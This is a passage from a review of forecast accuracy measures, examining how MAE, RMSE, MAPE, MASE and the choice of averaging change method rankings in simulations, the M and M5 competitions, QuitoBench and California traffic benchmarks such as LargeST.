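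In a second scenario, ten targets lie between 0 and 200 and every forecast is 1 unit too high, so MAE and RMSE are both 1. Baygin and colleagues report a MAPE of 43.2% after dropping the target of 0, and about half of that comes from a single target of 0.5. If the target of 0 is kept, the MAPE is infinite, and the scikit-learn function described earlier returns $4.5\times10^{14}$.

### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

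Constructed data are especially useful for testing large pretrained forecasting models, which may have been trained on the public test datasets. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a count in which only about 6% of 401 such datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. They tested TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter neural network that Google released in August 2026, on series they generated themselves.

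The experiment used nine processes to generate data, including steady fluctuation around a mean, seasonal patterns, a sudden jump in level, and intermittent demand, where most values are zero. Each process generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), 7,200 in all, and every method forecast the next 12 values. The classical methods were a seasonal naive forecast, the Theta method, automatic exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA (which chooses an autoregressive model for each series) and the average of the last three methods' forecasts.

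The main measure was MASE, with MAPE reported in the supporting material. On one of the seasonal processes, the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest MAPE (2.360%) and TimesFM-3 the second lowest (2.801%), while automatic ARIMA had the lowest MASE at every length of 48 observations or more. Ebrahim and El-Kotory attribute this difference in ranking to MAPE's unequal treatment of forecasts that are too high and too low.

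Based on the figures, the cause seems to be different. The MAPE table combines all four lengths in one row per process, while the quoted MASE ranking is for separate lengths. The next table gives MASE at each length, its average over the four lengths, and the MAPE.

| Method | MASE, 24 obs. | MASE, 48 | MASE, 96 | MASE, 200 | Average MASE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | **1.029** | 1.021 | 1.005 | 1.053 | **1.027** | **2.360%** |
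| TimesFM-3 | 1.321 | 1.295 | 1.124 | 1.161 | 1.225 | 2.801% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.284 | **1.014** | **0.886** | **0.886** | 1.268 | 2.862% |
| Average of three | 3.084 | 1.395 | 1.839 | 1.700 | 2.005 | 4.538% |
| Exponential smoothing | 3.602 | 1.720 | 2.407 | 1.085 | 2.204 | 4.986% |
| Theta | 4.146 | 1.944 | 2.910 | 4.155 | 3.289 | 7.471% |

Averaged over all lengths, MASE ranks the six methods in the same order as MAPE, and the ratio of MAPE to average MASE is between 2.26 and 2.30 for every method. Automatic ARIMA falls to third place because of the shortest series, which contain only two seasonal cycles. The procedure never fitted a seasonal model to these series, and its error on them was more than twice that of the seasonal naive forecast. Averaging over lengths can therefore produce the reversal by itself. Asymmetry probably has little to do with it, since the values on this process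 are all around 100. Calculating MAPE separately for each length would settle the question.

The same calculation gives similar results for the other processes. MAPE can be computed for eight of the nine, and on six of them it ranks all the methods in the same order as average MASE. On another seasonal process, only third and fourth place swap. The level of the remaining process wanders away from its starting point of 100, so its values differ more in size. There TimesFM-3 has the lowest MAPE and the average of three methods has the lowest MASE, but the margins are only about 2% and 1%, which could easily be due to chance.

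Intermittent demand is the process without a MAPE, which was undefined for all 800 series because about 70% of the values are zero. The chance that 12 consecutive values contain no zero is about one in two million. The other measures give strongly conflicting results. The table shows the results for series of 200 observations. RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error, is the counterpart of MASE for squared errors.

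| Method | MASE | RMSSE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.005 | 0.923 | **86.0%** |
| Theta | 0.943 | 0.718 | 170.0% |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.939 | **0.706** | 169.2% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.939 | **0.706** | 169.3% |
| Average of three | 0.940 | **0.706** | 169.2% |
| TimesFM-3 | **0.694** | 0.797 | 198.6% |

TimesFM-3 ranks first on MASE, fifth on RMSSE and last on sMAPE at all four lengths. It reports the median of its predicted distribution, which for this process is zero or close to it. To test whether this explains the rankings, Ebrahim and El-Kotory kept the model and its predicted distributions the same but reported the average of its nine predicted quantiles, which approximates the mean. Across the four lengths, RMSSE improved from 0.774–0.806 to 0.694–0.760, about level with the best methods, while MASE worsened from 0.683–0.780 to 0.915–1.002.

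Always forecasting zero gave an even lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every length (0.668 to 0.718), but a shop using that forecast would never order stock. The seasonal naive forecast wins on sMAPE because on this process it repeats the last value, which is often exactly zero, and the study counts a zero forecast of a true zero as perfect. TimesFM-3's forecasts are presumably close to zero but not exactly zero, which puts its sMAPE near the maximum of 200%.

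### Changing only the average

On the second seasonal process, generated by an exponential smoothing model, averaging across series lengths changes the ranking even though the measure stays the same. Although TimesFM-3 does not have the lowest MASE at any of the four lengths, it has the lowest average, at 0.854 against 0.912 for automatic ARIMA, because it is close to the best method at each length while its rivals do badly on the shortest series.

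The ranking can reverse when forecasters are scored by the number of series they win instead of by average error. On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 had a clearly lower average MASE than the seasonal naive forecast, but it was slightly less accurate on 64.5% to 72.0% of the series. Its lower average came from a minority of series where the seasonal naive forecast failed badly.

Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, studied this conflict in a simulation where the right answer is known. They compared the mean score, which averages scores over many series, with the mean rank, which ranks the forecasters on each series and averages their ranks. All outcomes came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster used that distribution and the other wrongly assumed a standard deviation of 0.85. The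 researchers scored forecasts of quantiles and whole distributions, and did not use RMSE, MAE or MAPE.

For the 99% quantile, the correct forecast is 2.33 and the wrong one is 1.98. Corani and colleagues generated 100,000 test sets at each of three lengths:

| Outcomes per test set | Mean score, correct | Mean score, wrong | Mean rank, correct | Mean rank, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **0.05** | 0.06 | 1.91 | **1.09** |
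| 28 | **0.05** | 0.06 | 1.58 | **1.42** |
| 100 | **0.05** | 0.06 | **1.37** | 1.63 |

With four outcomes per test set, the wrong forecaster, whose forecast is lower, scores better on 91% of test sets. Most test sets this short contain no outcome as high as 1.98, and the lower forecast then scores slightly better. When a test set does contain one, the lower forecast scores much worse. The mean score reflects the size of those losses, but the mean rank does not. The correct forecaster comes first on both measures once each test set is long enough to contain some high outcomes.

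When mean ranks and mean scaled scores conflict, Corani and colleagues recommend trusting the mean scaled scores. Their argument extends to point forecasts across places, because the mean rank of two forecasters depends on how many places each one wins, while the mean score depends on how much it wins by. Skewed data and few observations per place, both common for small places, make a conflict more likely. Without scaling, large places would dominate the mean score.

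### How often reversals occur

These experiments prove that reversals can happen and explain why, but they do not show how often this occurs in practice. Baygin and colleagues chose inputs that make each effect easy to see. They planned to measure how common the effects are by auditing 200 published articles and running a test on four public datasets, but have done neither. Gneiting's optimist and pessimist ignore the data, unlike most real forecasters.

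The TimesFM-3 simulation compared methods used in practice, but nearly all its series had levels of around 100, so it hardly tested what happens when places differ greatly in size. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also checked how closely their simulated series resemble 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. By their criterion, the nine processes covered 48.5% of the real series, and varying the processes' parameters at random raised this to 75.8%. For each real series, they then used the ten most similar simulated series to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with automatic ARIMA. These predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with the actual results, so the simulated series were almost no help in predicting which method would do better on similar real ones.

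## Forecasting competitions and general benchmarks

Measuring how often a change of error measure changes the ranking requires real data, because a simulation contains only the differences in size that its designer put there. Forecasting competitions and benchmarks test many methods on large collections of real series. Most of these series are economic statistics, shop sales or computing workloads, and few describe places. But errors for a product that sells 1,000 units a day usually outweigh errors for one that sells 10 in RMSE and MAE, just as errors for a motorway usually outweigh those for a rural road.

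### RMSE rankings that do not repeat

Chatfield, as noted earlier, traced the RMSE ranking in the 1982 M-competition to five of its 1,001 series. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988), published in the same journal volume as Chatfield's note, also concluded that methods with a good mean squared error owed it to a few series, because of those series' scale. When Carbone and Armstrong asked 145 experts in 1982 which measure they preferred for comparing methods, practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other, and academics favoured it even more strongly.

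If a few series decide a ranking, a different sample of series should give a different ranking. Armstrong and Collopy tested this in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition and split each group into five subsamples of about 20. In every subsample they ranked the methods, 11 for the annual series and 13 for the quarterly, by each of six measures. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of subsamples, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

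Three of the six measures compare a method's error on each series with the error from repeating the last value. Percent Better is the share of series on which the method has the smaller error. The other two are the geometric mean and the median of the ratio between the two errors.

| Measure | Average rank correlation between subsamples | Series needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.20 | 170 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 | 55 |
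| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 |
| Geometric mean of error ratios | 0.53 | 18 |
| Median of error ratios | 0.58 | 19 |
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 18 |

For forecasts one year ahead, the last column shows how many annual series each measure would need to match the statistical significance that Percent Better reaches with 18. RMSE would need more than nine times as many series as Percent Better.

The averages cover four tests, and RMSE did not come last in every one. Its rankings repeated better than MAPE's for forecasts six years ahead (0.54 against 0.30), but did not repeat at all for forecasts eight quarters ahead (−0.13). Armstrong and Collopy did not test MAE.

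A measure can rank methods consistently and still rank them poorly. Percent Better ignores the size of errors, so a method scores well if it narrowly beats a forecast that repeats the last value on most series, even if it fails badly on the rest. Armstrong and Collopy averaged the rankings from all six measures into a consensus ranking. MAPE's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the consensus, Percent Better's 0.69 and RMSE's 0.62. They recommended the median absolute percentage error for choosing between methods on many series and advised against RMSE. They thought RMSE might suit cases where large errors matter most, such as electricity shortages, if the series are similar in scale.

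### Agreement between measures

Armstrong and Collopy also compared how different measures ranked forecasting methods on the same series. With 18 annual series, the rank correlation averaged 0.34 across the 15 pairs of measures, and it was −0.31 between RMSE and the median of error ratios. With all 90 annual series, the average rose to 0.68 and the correlation between those two measures rose to 0.79, so much of the disagreement in the small sample was noise. But the correlation between RMSE and MAPE rose only from 0.44 to 0.51, a level at which two measures typically rank about a third of all pairs of methods in opposite orders.

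Later work found closer agreement. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022) reported, from a large empirical study, that the relative ranking of methods differs little between measures, especially those of the same family (percentage, relative or scaled errors). Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, ran statistical tests on the results of the third M-competition and found a significant relationship among the accuracy measures. The rankings are therefore related, but two significantly correlated measures can still put many pairs of methods in a different order.

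The 2022 study focused on average ranked accuracy, which removes most of the effect of place size. Forecasters are ranked separately on each series, so a large series can't outweigh a small one. In the earlier example with three places, a different forecaster won on each of pooled RMSE, MAE and MAPE. But at any single place, squaring the three forecasters' absolute errors or dividing them by the same true value doesn't change their order. On all three measures, P's mean rank is therefore 2.33, and Q and R tie at 1.83.

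With many observations per series, the measures can still disagree within a series, for example when one forecaster makes a few large misses. Averaging ranks across series also hides some of this disagreement. If MAE favours one method and RMSE the other on 300 series, and the reverse happens on another 300, each method's mean rank is almost the same under both measures. The small discrepancies are good evidence that the measures agree about which methods usually do well on a series, but they provide little evidence about scores pooled over places of very different size, which is how many benchmarks report their results.

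### The M5 competition

The M5 competition of 2020 shows how much the weighting can matter. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports the results of 5,507 teams that forecast 28 days of unit sales for 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores across three US states. The teams submitted forecasts for 30,490 series, one for each product in each store. The organizers then combined these forecasts at 12 levels, from a product in one store through departments, stores and states to total sales, for a total of 42,840 series.

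The organizers scored each series by its RMSSE, the scaled RMSE from the last section. They chose squared errors because many daily sales are zero, and absolute errors would have rewarded forecasts close to zero. They weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars. Every level of aggregation adds up to the same total sales, so every level has the same weight. The single series for total sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 series at the bottom level combined.

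The table shows five of the top 50 teams. Bold marks the lowest error among the 50. For the last column, the organizers ranked the 50 teams and a benchmark on each of the 42,840 series, then ordered them by average rank.

| Team (final place) | Total sales | Categories | Departments in a store | Products in a store | Overall | Position by mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YJ_STU (1st) | 0.199 | 0.277 | **0.573** | 0.884 | **0.520** | 13th |
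| Matthias (2nd) | 0.186 | **0.246** | 0.594 | 0.907 | 0.528 | 48th |
| wyzJack_STU (6th) | 0.248 | 0.319 | 0.584 | **0.875** | 0.544 | 4th |
| SHJ (8th) | 0.279 | 0.336 | 0.586 | 0.878 | 0.547 | 1st |
| Daniela A (28th) | **0.162** | 0.278 | 0.679 | 0.892 | 0.561 | 45th |

The winner had the lowest error at only four of the 12 levels. The runner-up had the lowest error at four others but ranked 48th or 49th of the 50 at all three product levels. Its mean rank was worse than the benchmark's, a standard exponential smoothing method that only 415 teams had beaten on the official score.

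The 154 series above the level of single products carry three quarters of the weight in the official score but only 0.4% in the mean rank. The teams also differed much more on the large series. Among the top 50, errors on total sales ranged from 0.162 to 0.359, while errors on products in a store ranged only from 0.875 to 0.912. Total sales is a single series over 28 days, but a difference of 0.1 in its error changes the overall score by 0.008, the gap between first and second place.

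Makridakis and colleagues conclude that the winning teams concentrated on expensive and fast-selling products, where the official score gave the most credit. That is reasonable for a retailer that cares about revenue, but a manager responsible for thousands of slow-selling products would have been better off with the eighth-placed method.

### Would the M5 ranking hold again?

Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, repeated the kind of test that Armstrong and Collopy had run, on far more data. They split the 30,490 bottom-level series at random into two halves, ranked the leading teams on each half and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They call the average correlation over 76 such splits the rank stability. The next table uses the competition's scaled RMSE throughout and varies only the averaging.

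| How the average weights the series | Rank stability, top 5 teams | Rank stability, top 50 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Every series equally | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Every level equally, and every series equally within a level | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Every level equally, and series by sales value within a level (official) | 0.29 | 0.56 |

Each half contains over 15,000 series, each for one product in one store, but the order of the five best teams on the official score in one half poorly predicts their order in the other. Their scores were close, between 0.520 and 0.536, so some change in order is expected. However, the five teams keep almost the same order when every series counts equally, so the instability comes mainly from the few large series that dominate the official score.

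For the top five teams, stability was 0.74 for MAE and 0.83 for WAPE, averaged with equal weight per level. For the top 50 teams, the stability of MAE was 0.98 on products in a store, 0.71 on total sales and 0.44 on the seven departments. More series do not necessarily make a benchmark more reliable if a few of them carry most of the weight.

Rankings were less stable over time. Hewamalage and colleagues compared rankings on the first and last 14 days of the test period. The correlation was −0.14 for the official score, and none of the nine measures they tried exceeded 0.10. Forecasts for the second fortnight reach further ahead, so a method could be better at one half than the other. But for products in a store the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.91, so the longer horizon alone does not explain the result for the whole dataset.

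Hewamalage and colleagues also checked how closely the measures agree in ranking the 50 leading teams. Replacing squared with absolute errors changed little, as the two scaled measures, RMSSE and MASE, had a rank correlation of 0.94. This fits the finding that measures of one family agree. Weighting by sales value changed much more, and MAE with and without those weights had a correlation of only 0.26. The official score had a correlation of 0.79 with unweighted MAE, 0.54 with WAPE and 0.49 with sMAPE. They caution that correlations involving an unstable measure are unreliable.

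A measure can be highly stable without being sensible. sMAPE had a stability of 1.00 on products in a store, the highest of any measure at that level. But when the researchers multiplied each team's forecasts by the constant that minimized sMAPE there, that constant was zero for every team, so a forecast of no sales would rank above all of them.

A compromise between the two extremes may be possible. In another test with only two levels, total sales and products in a store, the ranking of the top 50 lost little stability when total sales received 5% of the weight. Even at 5%, total sales count about 1,500 times as much as an average product series.

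### Two measures and two averages in QuitoBench

*QuitoBench*, published in March 2026, tests ten models on 1,290 computing workloads, the request traffic of application services at the payment company Alipay. The 18 test settings vary the length of history the model can see, the forecast horizon and whether the model forecasts related channels together. Five of the models are neural networks that the researchers trained on Alipay data, three are large pretrained models used without further training, and two are simple statistical methods.

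The four columns of the next table rank the models by mean rank over all workloads and settings and by plain average error, each with MAE and with squared error. The first three columns come directly from the published results. The last is calculated from the published average squared errors for the researchers' eight groups of workloads.

| Model | Type | Mean rank, MAE | Mean rank, squared error | Average MAE | Average squared error |
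|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | trained | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chronos-2 | pretrained | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | pretrained | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| PatchTST | trained | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| TiRex | pretrained | 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| iTransformer | trained | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| TSMixer | trained | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| DLinear | trained | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | statistical | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
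| Seasonal naive | statistical | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The researchers call their findings "neither metric-dependent nor benchmark-specific", partly because the first two rankings have a correlation of 0.733. Much of that correlation comes from CrossFormer being first and the same three models being last in both rankings. Among the six models in between, the correlation is −0.26.

Eight of the 45 pairs of models change order between the two columns. Each consists of a pretrained model and a trained one, and squared error always ranks the trained one higher. The researchers had trained all five trained models on squared error, so matching the training loss to the measure probably explains part of the shift. The 0.733 supports the claim that CrossFormer is strong and the simple methods are weak, but not a choice between, say, Chronos-2 and PatchTST.

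The agreement also depends on the data. Across the eight groups, the correlation between the two rankings ranges from 0.98 for workloads with a strong trend and a regular pattern to 0.44 for workloads that have a trend and a daily cycle but are otherwise irregular.

In 54.4% of cases, each a single workload in a single setting, one model is best on both MAE and squared error. This is well above the roughly 10% expected if the two measures were unrelated and all ten models were equally likely to win. But an engineer who picks a model for each workload separately would pick a different one almost half the time after switching measures. The loss in accuracy may often be small, because the best models perform similarly. For example, the average difference between CrossFormer and Chronos-2 is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences between them.

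Changing the averaging rule reorders the models as much as changing the error measure does. Chronos-2 is second by mean rank on MAE, at 3.36, but fifth by average MAE, at 0.314. Ranking the models by average MAE puts the first eight in the same order as ranking them by mean rank on squared error.

The length of history may explain the difference between average MAE and mean rank. When models saw only 96 past values, the pretrained models had an average MAE of 0.455, against 0.343 for the trained ones. The pretrained models did better with 576 values (0.256 against 0.293) and with 1,024 (0.245 against 0.299). They have smaller advantages in two thirds of the settings and a large disadvantage in the remaining third, and that disadvantage affects average MAE more than mean rank.

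CrossFormer loses first place when squared errors are simply averaged, with TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex ranking above it. The cause is one of the eight groups, whose workloads have a strong trend, no clear daily cycle and little regularity. CrossFormer's average squared error is 586.5 in that group and at most 6.0 in each of the other seven. The group contains about one in eight workloads but accounts for 97% of CrossFormer's total squared error, so it almost entirely determines the ranking.

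## Traffic benchmarks on road networks of different size

The four California highway networks in *LargeST* differ in size but share one forecasting task. All readings come from main-lane sensors in the state transport department's monitoring system. The models use the last three hours of traffic, in 15-minute steps, to forecast the next three hours. Training uses the first 60% of 2019, and testing uses the last 20%.

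The benchmark compared twelve methods. One is a naive forecast that repeats the last value for all twelve steps. Another, LSTM, is a neural network that ignores the connections between sensors. The other ten are neural networks that also learn how traffic at one sensor relates to traffic at others. The next table includes five of these ten: GWNET, D2STGNN, AGCRN, STGODE and STGCN.

### Different winners on every network

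The table gives the model with the lowest average score over the three hours and, in brackets, how much higher the runner-up's score was.

| Network | Methods that ran | Lowest MAE | Lowest RMSE | Lowest MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego (716) | 12 | GWNET, 17.74 (0.6%) | D2STGNN, 29.51 (0.4%) | D2STGNN, 11.54% (2.9%) |
| Bay Area (2,352) | 12 | D2STGNN, 20.71 (1.0%) | GWNET, 33.41 (0.7%) | D2STGNN, 15.04% (12.0%) |
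| Greater Los Angeles (3,834) | 9 | AGCRN, 20.25 (4.7%) | GWNET, 33.58 (3.8%) | AGCRN, 12.87% (2.4%) |
| California (8,600) | 6 | STGODE, 20.77 (2.7%) | GWNET, 34.20 (0.6%) | STGCN, 16.53% (1.6%) |

No model is best on all three measures on any network, and on California a different model is best on each measure. STGODE has the lowest MAE there but the highest RMSE of the four models that use connections between sensors (36.60), so its errors vary more in size than GWNET's. GWNET has the lowest RMSE of those four and the highest MAPE (17.40%). The researchers note that STGODE and STGCN beat GWNET on some measures but have two to ten times as many parameters.

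The three-way split on California depends on how far ahead the models forecast. GWNET is best on all three measures at 45 minutes, and STGCN is best on all three at three hours. At 90 minutes and in the average over all twelve steps, the best model depends on the measure. The average therefore doesn't show that one model is clearly best for an engineer who needs only 45-minute or only three-hour forecasts.

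### Margins and noise

*LargeST* ran each experiment twice with different random seeds and reports no spread between the runs. More repeats would have taken a lot of computing time, since training GWNET once on California took 113 hours.

A second set of scores gives a rough idea of the noise. *A Compact Model for Large-Scale Time Series Forecasting* (Yeh, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduced UltraSTF and compared it with many of the same models on the same four road networks. Its scores for the older models differ from those in *LargeST*, presumably because they come from other training runs. Ten neural networks appear in both tables, which gives 33 pairs of scores for the same model on the same road network. The median gap within a pair is 1.2% for MAE, 0.8% for RMSE and 1.7% for MAPE. The largest gaps are 5.9%, 6.1% and 15.3%, all for one model in San Diego.

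Six of the twelve margins in the table above are smaller than the typical gap for their measure. The model with the lowest error also changes in three of the twelve cases in the second set. In San Diego, D2STGNN replaces GWNET for MAE and another model has the lowest MAPE, while in the Bay Area AGCRN has the lowest MAE. The disagreement between measures in San Diego could therefore be due to chance.

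The reversals between MAE and RMSE are more reliable on the two larger networks. In Greater Los Angeles, GWNET's MAE is 4.7% higher than AGCRN's in one set and 3.0% higher in the other, while AGCRN's RMSE is 3.8% and 7.6% higher than GWNET's. On California, GWNET's MAE is 4.6% and 1.7% higher than STGODE's, while STGODE's RMSE is 7.0% and 9.6% higher than GWNET's. Which model has the lowest MAPE on California is much less certain, because STGCN is only slightly ahead of STGODE in the second set, at 16.16% against 16.19%.

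Random seeds may account for only part of the gaps, and differences in software and settings probably matter as well. In *ST-GFM* (2026), a paper on forecasting traffic speeds, the standard deviation of the model's MAE across seeds never exceeds 0.014 on 207 sensors in Los Angeles. That is about half a percent of a good model's MAE, which is around 3.

### Models that ran out of memory

Network size affects which models can run. *LargeST* used a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory and reduced the batch size, the number of examples a model processes at once, to as few as four. Three models still didn't fit in memory on the Greater Los Angeles network, and three more didn't fit on the California network.

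Some of the best models could not run on the larger networks. D2STGNN took four of the six first places on the two smaller networks but could not run on the two larger ones. AGCRN had the lowest MAE and MAPE in Greater Los Angeles but could not run on California. GWNET, D2STGNN, AGCRN and STGODE had the lowest MAE in turn across the four networks, but this doesn't show that each network suits a different model, because the models compared also changed.

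Comparing only the six methods that ran on every network removes most of the disagreement between measures. GWNET then has the lowest MAE, RMSE and MAPE in San Diego, the Bay Area and Greater Los Angeles, in both sets of scores. The measures disagree only on California, the largest network. The benchmark can't show whether this is because California adds 1,698 sensors outside the three regions or because each model has to learn 8,600 sensors at once, often with smaller batches.

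Newer comparisons also test fewer rivals on the larger networks. *SqLinear* (2026), which proposes a model that divides the map into compact patches, compares it with eleven rivals in the Bay Area, nine in Greater Los Angeles and seven in California. *Nested Spatio-Temporal Time Series Forecasting* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also compares its model, NEST, with eleven, nine and seven rivals on these networks. In *SqLinear*, D2STGNN has the lowest MAPE of all the rivals in the Bay Area but no score on the two larger networks.

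### Busier and quieter roads

A naive forecast applies the same rule to every network and learns nothing, so any difference in its scores between networks comes from the roads. The next table combines the naive scores in *LargeST* with the mean traffic flow on each network from *FaST* (2026), a paper on long-range traffic forecasting. The last row subtracts the three regions' share from the California figures. Its values are approximate because the calculation assumes that every sensor has the same number of scored readings and that each score pools the readings from all sensors.

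| Network | Sensors | Mean flow | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 716 | 244 | 60.8 | 87.4 | 41.9% |
| Bay Area | 2,352 | 240 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 48.9% |
| Greater Los Angeles | 3,834 | 277 | 59.6 | 86.2 | 38.8% |
| All California | 8,600 | 237 | 54.1 | 79.0 | 41.6% |
| California outside the three regions | 1,698 | about 142 | about 36 | about 53 | about 38% |

The naive forecast has its lowest MAE on California, the largest network, because the state includes quieter roads, where errors measured in vehicles are smaller. San Diego and the Bay Area have nearly the same mean flow, but the MAPE is seven percentage points higher in the Bay Area, probably because more of its readings are low.

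Similar raw scores can hide a difference in skill. GWNET's MAE is nearly the same in Greater Los Angeles (21.20) and California (21.72), but it is 36% of the naive forecast's MAE in Greater Los Angeles and 40% in California, so GWNET improves less on the naive forecast in California. In San Diego, GWNET's MAE is 29% of the naive forecast's.

Yeh and colleagues tested the effect of region by training a model in one region and scoring it in the others. UltraSTF forecasts each sensor from that sensor's own history, so it can be trained on one network and tested on another. After training in Greater Los Angeles, it had an MAE of 16.46 in San Diego, 16.79 in Greater Los Angeles and 17.68 in the Bay Area. Because the model was the same in all three tests, these differences come from the roads. The model trained in Los Angeles also did as well in San Diego as the version trained there, which had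 an MAE of 16.48.

Traffic on the same roads can also change from one year to the next. In *STGformer*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on 2019 data and tested them on data from 2020, when the pandemic disrupted traffic. In San Diego, GWNET's MAE rose from 17.74 to 24.58 (39%), its RMSE from 29.62 to 37.61 (27%), and its MAPE from 11.88% to 27.89% (a 135% increase). Models trained on busy roads probably forecast too much traffic once those roads were quiet, an error that MAPE penalizes more heavily than MAE or RMSE.

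The change of year also made the best model depend on the error measure more often. This happened on two of Wang and colleagues' three networks in the ordinary 2019 test, and on all three in the 2020 test. In the 2020 test, STGformer had the lowest MAE on every network, but older models had the lowest MAPE on every network and the lowest RMSE on two.

### Newer models on the same roads

Papers that propose a new model usually report that it wins on every measure. UltraSTF has the lowest average MAE, RMSE and MAPE on all four California networks, and the SqLinear paper reports the same result for its own model. NEST wins on all three measures on the three networks where Ai and colleagues tested it. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Spatio-Temporal Forecasting Beyond the Closed-World Setting*, tested their model, VaryST, on four older Californian networks with 170 to 883 sensors,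 and it also won on every measure.

The best rival is more informative than the winner, because researchers have good reason to tune their own model until it ranks first on every measure. The next table counts the networks on which the best model differs between RMSE, MAE and MAPE, and then those on which the best rival differs.

| Paper | Networks | Disagree about the best model | Disagree about the best rival |
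|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| *SqLinear* | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Ai and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guo and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 10 |

In the Bay Area, for example, a different model comes closest to UltraSTF on each measure. Ai and colleagues' results are the exception, because PatchSTG is second on every measure on all three of their networks. The order of the remaining models still depends on the measure on each network.

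*Learning Local Heterogeneity and Cross-Region Context for Large-Scale Traffic Forecasting* (2026) shows the same pattern. Its model, LoReST, ranks first on all four California networks, but in San Diego the best competing model on MAE and MAPE is not the best on RMSE. The paper calculates LoReST's improvement against a different competing model for each measure, uses a single random seed, and takes most of the competing models' scores from an earlier paper.

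Whether a model wins on all three metrics can also depend on which published results for its rival are used. On California, SqLinear has an MAE of 17.44, an RMSE of 29.95 and a MAPE of 12.48%. Its paper reports 17.75, 30.11 and 13.77% for PatchSTG, so SqLinear wins on all three. Ai and colleagues report 17.35, 29.79 and 12.79% for PatchSTG, and against those scores SqLinear would win only on MAPE.

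*ST-GFM* is unusual in reporting that its own model ranks first on some metrics but not others. On 325 sensors around San Francisco Bay, its model has the lowest MAE and MAPE of thirteen methods at every horizon, but T-Graphormer has the lowest RMSE. In Los Angeles, the models with the lowest MAE and the lowest RMSE also differ for forecasts an hour ahead. The paper attributes this to training its model on absolute error, which reduces typical errors more than the largest ones. Unit size probably has little to do with the different rankings, because the models forecast speeds, which vary much less from road to road than vehicle counts do.

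The measures that researchers emphasize vary:

- *SqLinear* gives its average gains as 2.30% in MAE and 5.89% in MAPE. By the same calculation, the gain in RMSE is about 1.3%, which the summary leaves out.
- Ai and colleagues report gains on all three measures but draw attention to MAPE, where NEST improves by more than 10% in the Bay Area and on California.
- LoReST's headline figures are for MAE, followed by an average of the gains on all three measures.
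- *Local Truncation Error-Guided Neural ODEs for Large Scale Traffic Forecasting* (2026) rests its main claim on RMSE, with 28.89 on California.

Most of the additional tests rely on MAE. Yeh and colleagues used it to choose their model's settings and to test transfer between regions. *SqLinear* uses it to summarize longer-range forecasts, as do Ai and colleagues. Two models in this group, LoReST and VaryST, are also trained on absolute error, which favours forecasts near the median.

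Few of these papers explain how they score zeros. Wang and colleagues leave them out of all three measures as noisy data. *LargeST* deliberately keeps sensors with many missing readings, but neither it nor Yeh and colleagues state a rule for scoring those readings. Their MAPEs are 10% to 50%, so if the test data contain exact zeros, those zeros cannot have been scored with a tiny floor under the denominator, which would have pushed MAPE into the millions of percent. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether zeros count in MAE and RMSE. Wang and colleagues print the same scores as *LargeST* for most older models, so their comparison is fair only if both papers followed the same rule.

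### Which sensors cause a reversal

The tables in these papers give one error per measure and road network, sometimes split by forecast horizon but never by sensor. The subtraction that isolated the quieter Californian roads works only for the naive forecast, because researchers train a separate version of each neural network on each dataset. Subtracting GWNET's regional scores from its California score therefore does not give its error on the quieter roads.

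This leaves the explanations for good scores largely untested. *Local Truncation Error-Guided Neural ODEs for Large Scale Traffic Forecasting* cites its model's low RMSE as evidence that the model captures sudden traffic shocks. Slightly better forecasts for the busiest motorways on ordinary days could lower RMSE as much. Ai and colleagues attribute NEST's gain in MAPE to handling volatile data, but better forecasts at night or on small roads could produce it too.

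TSMixer, one of the competing methods that Yeh and colleagues tested, ranks fourth of 17 methods in Greater Los Angeles on both MAE (20.41) and MAPE (13.19%). But its RMSE is 85.02, close to the naive forecast's 86.19 and more than twice that of most other models. A few very large errors could produce this gap. If one forecast in a thousand missed by 2,500 vehicles and the rest had an RMSE of about 31, the overall RMSE would be 85, and those misses would add only 2.5 to the MAE. The large errors could all come from four of the 3,834 sensors, which an engineer could switch to a simpler method, or they could be scattered across the network.

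## Epidemic, population and air quality forecasts

Traffic researchers usually report RMSE, MAE and MAPE together and rarely explain what each is for. Epidemiologists have debated in print how much a large state should count compared with a small one, and researchers who study population, air quality and air traffic have made their own choices. These practices differ partly because researchers may want to know different things, such as the total harm that errors cause, whether small places get forecasts as good as large ones, or how well forecasters did given the difficulty of the task.

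### Missed deaths in large and small states

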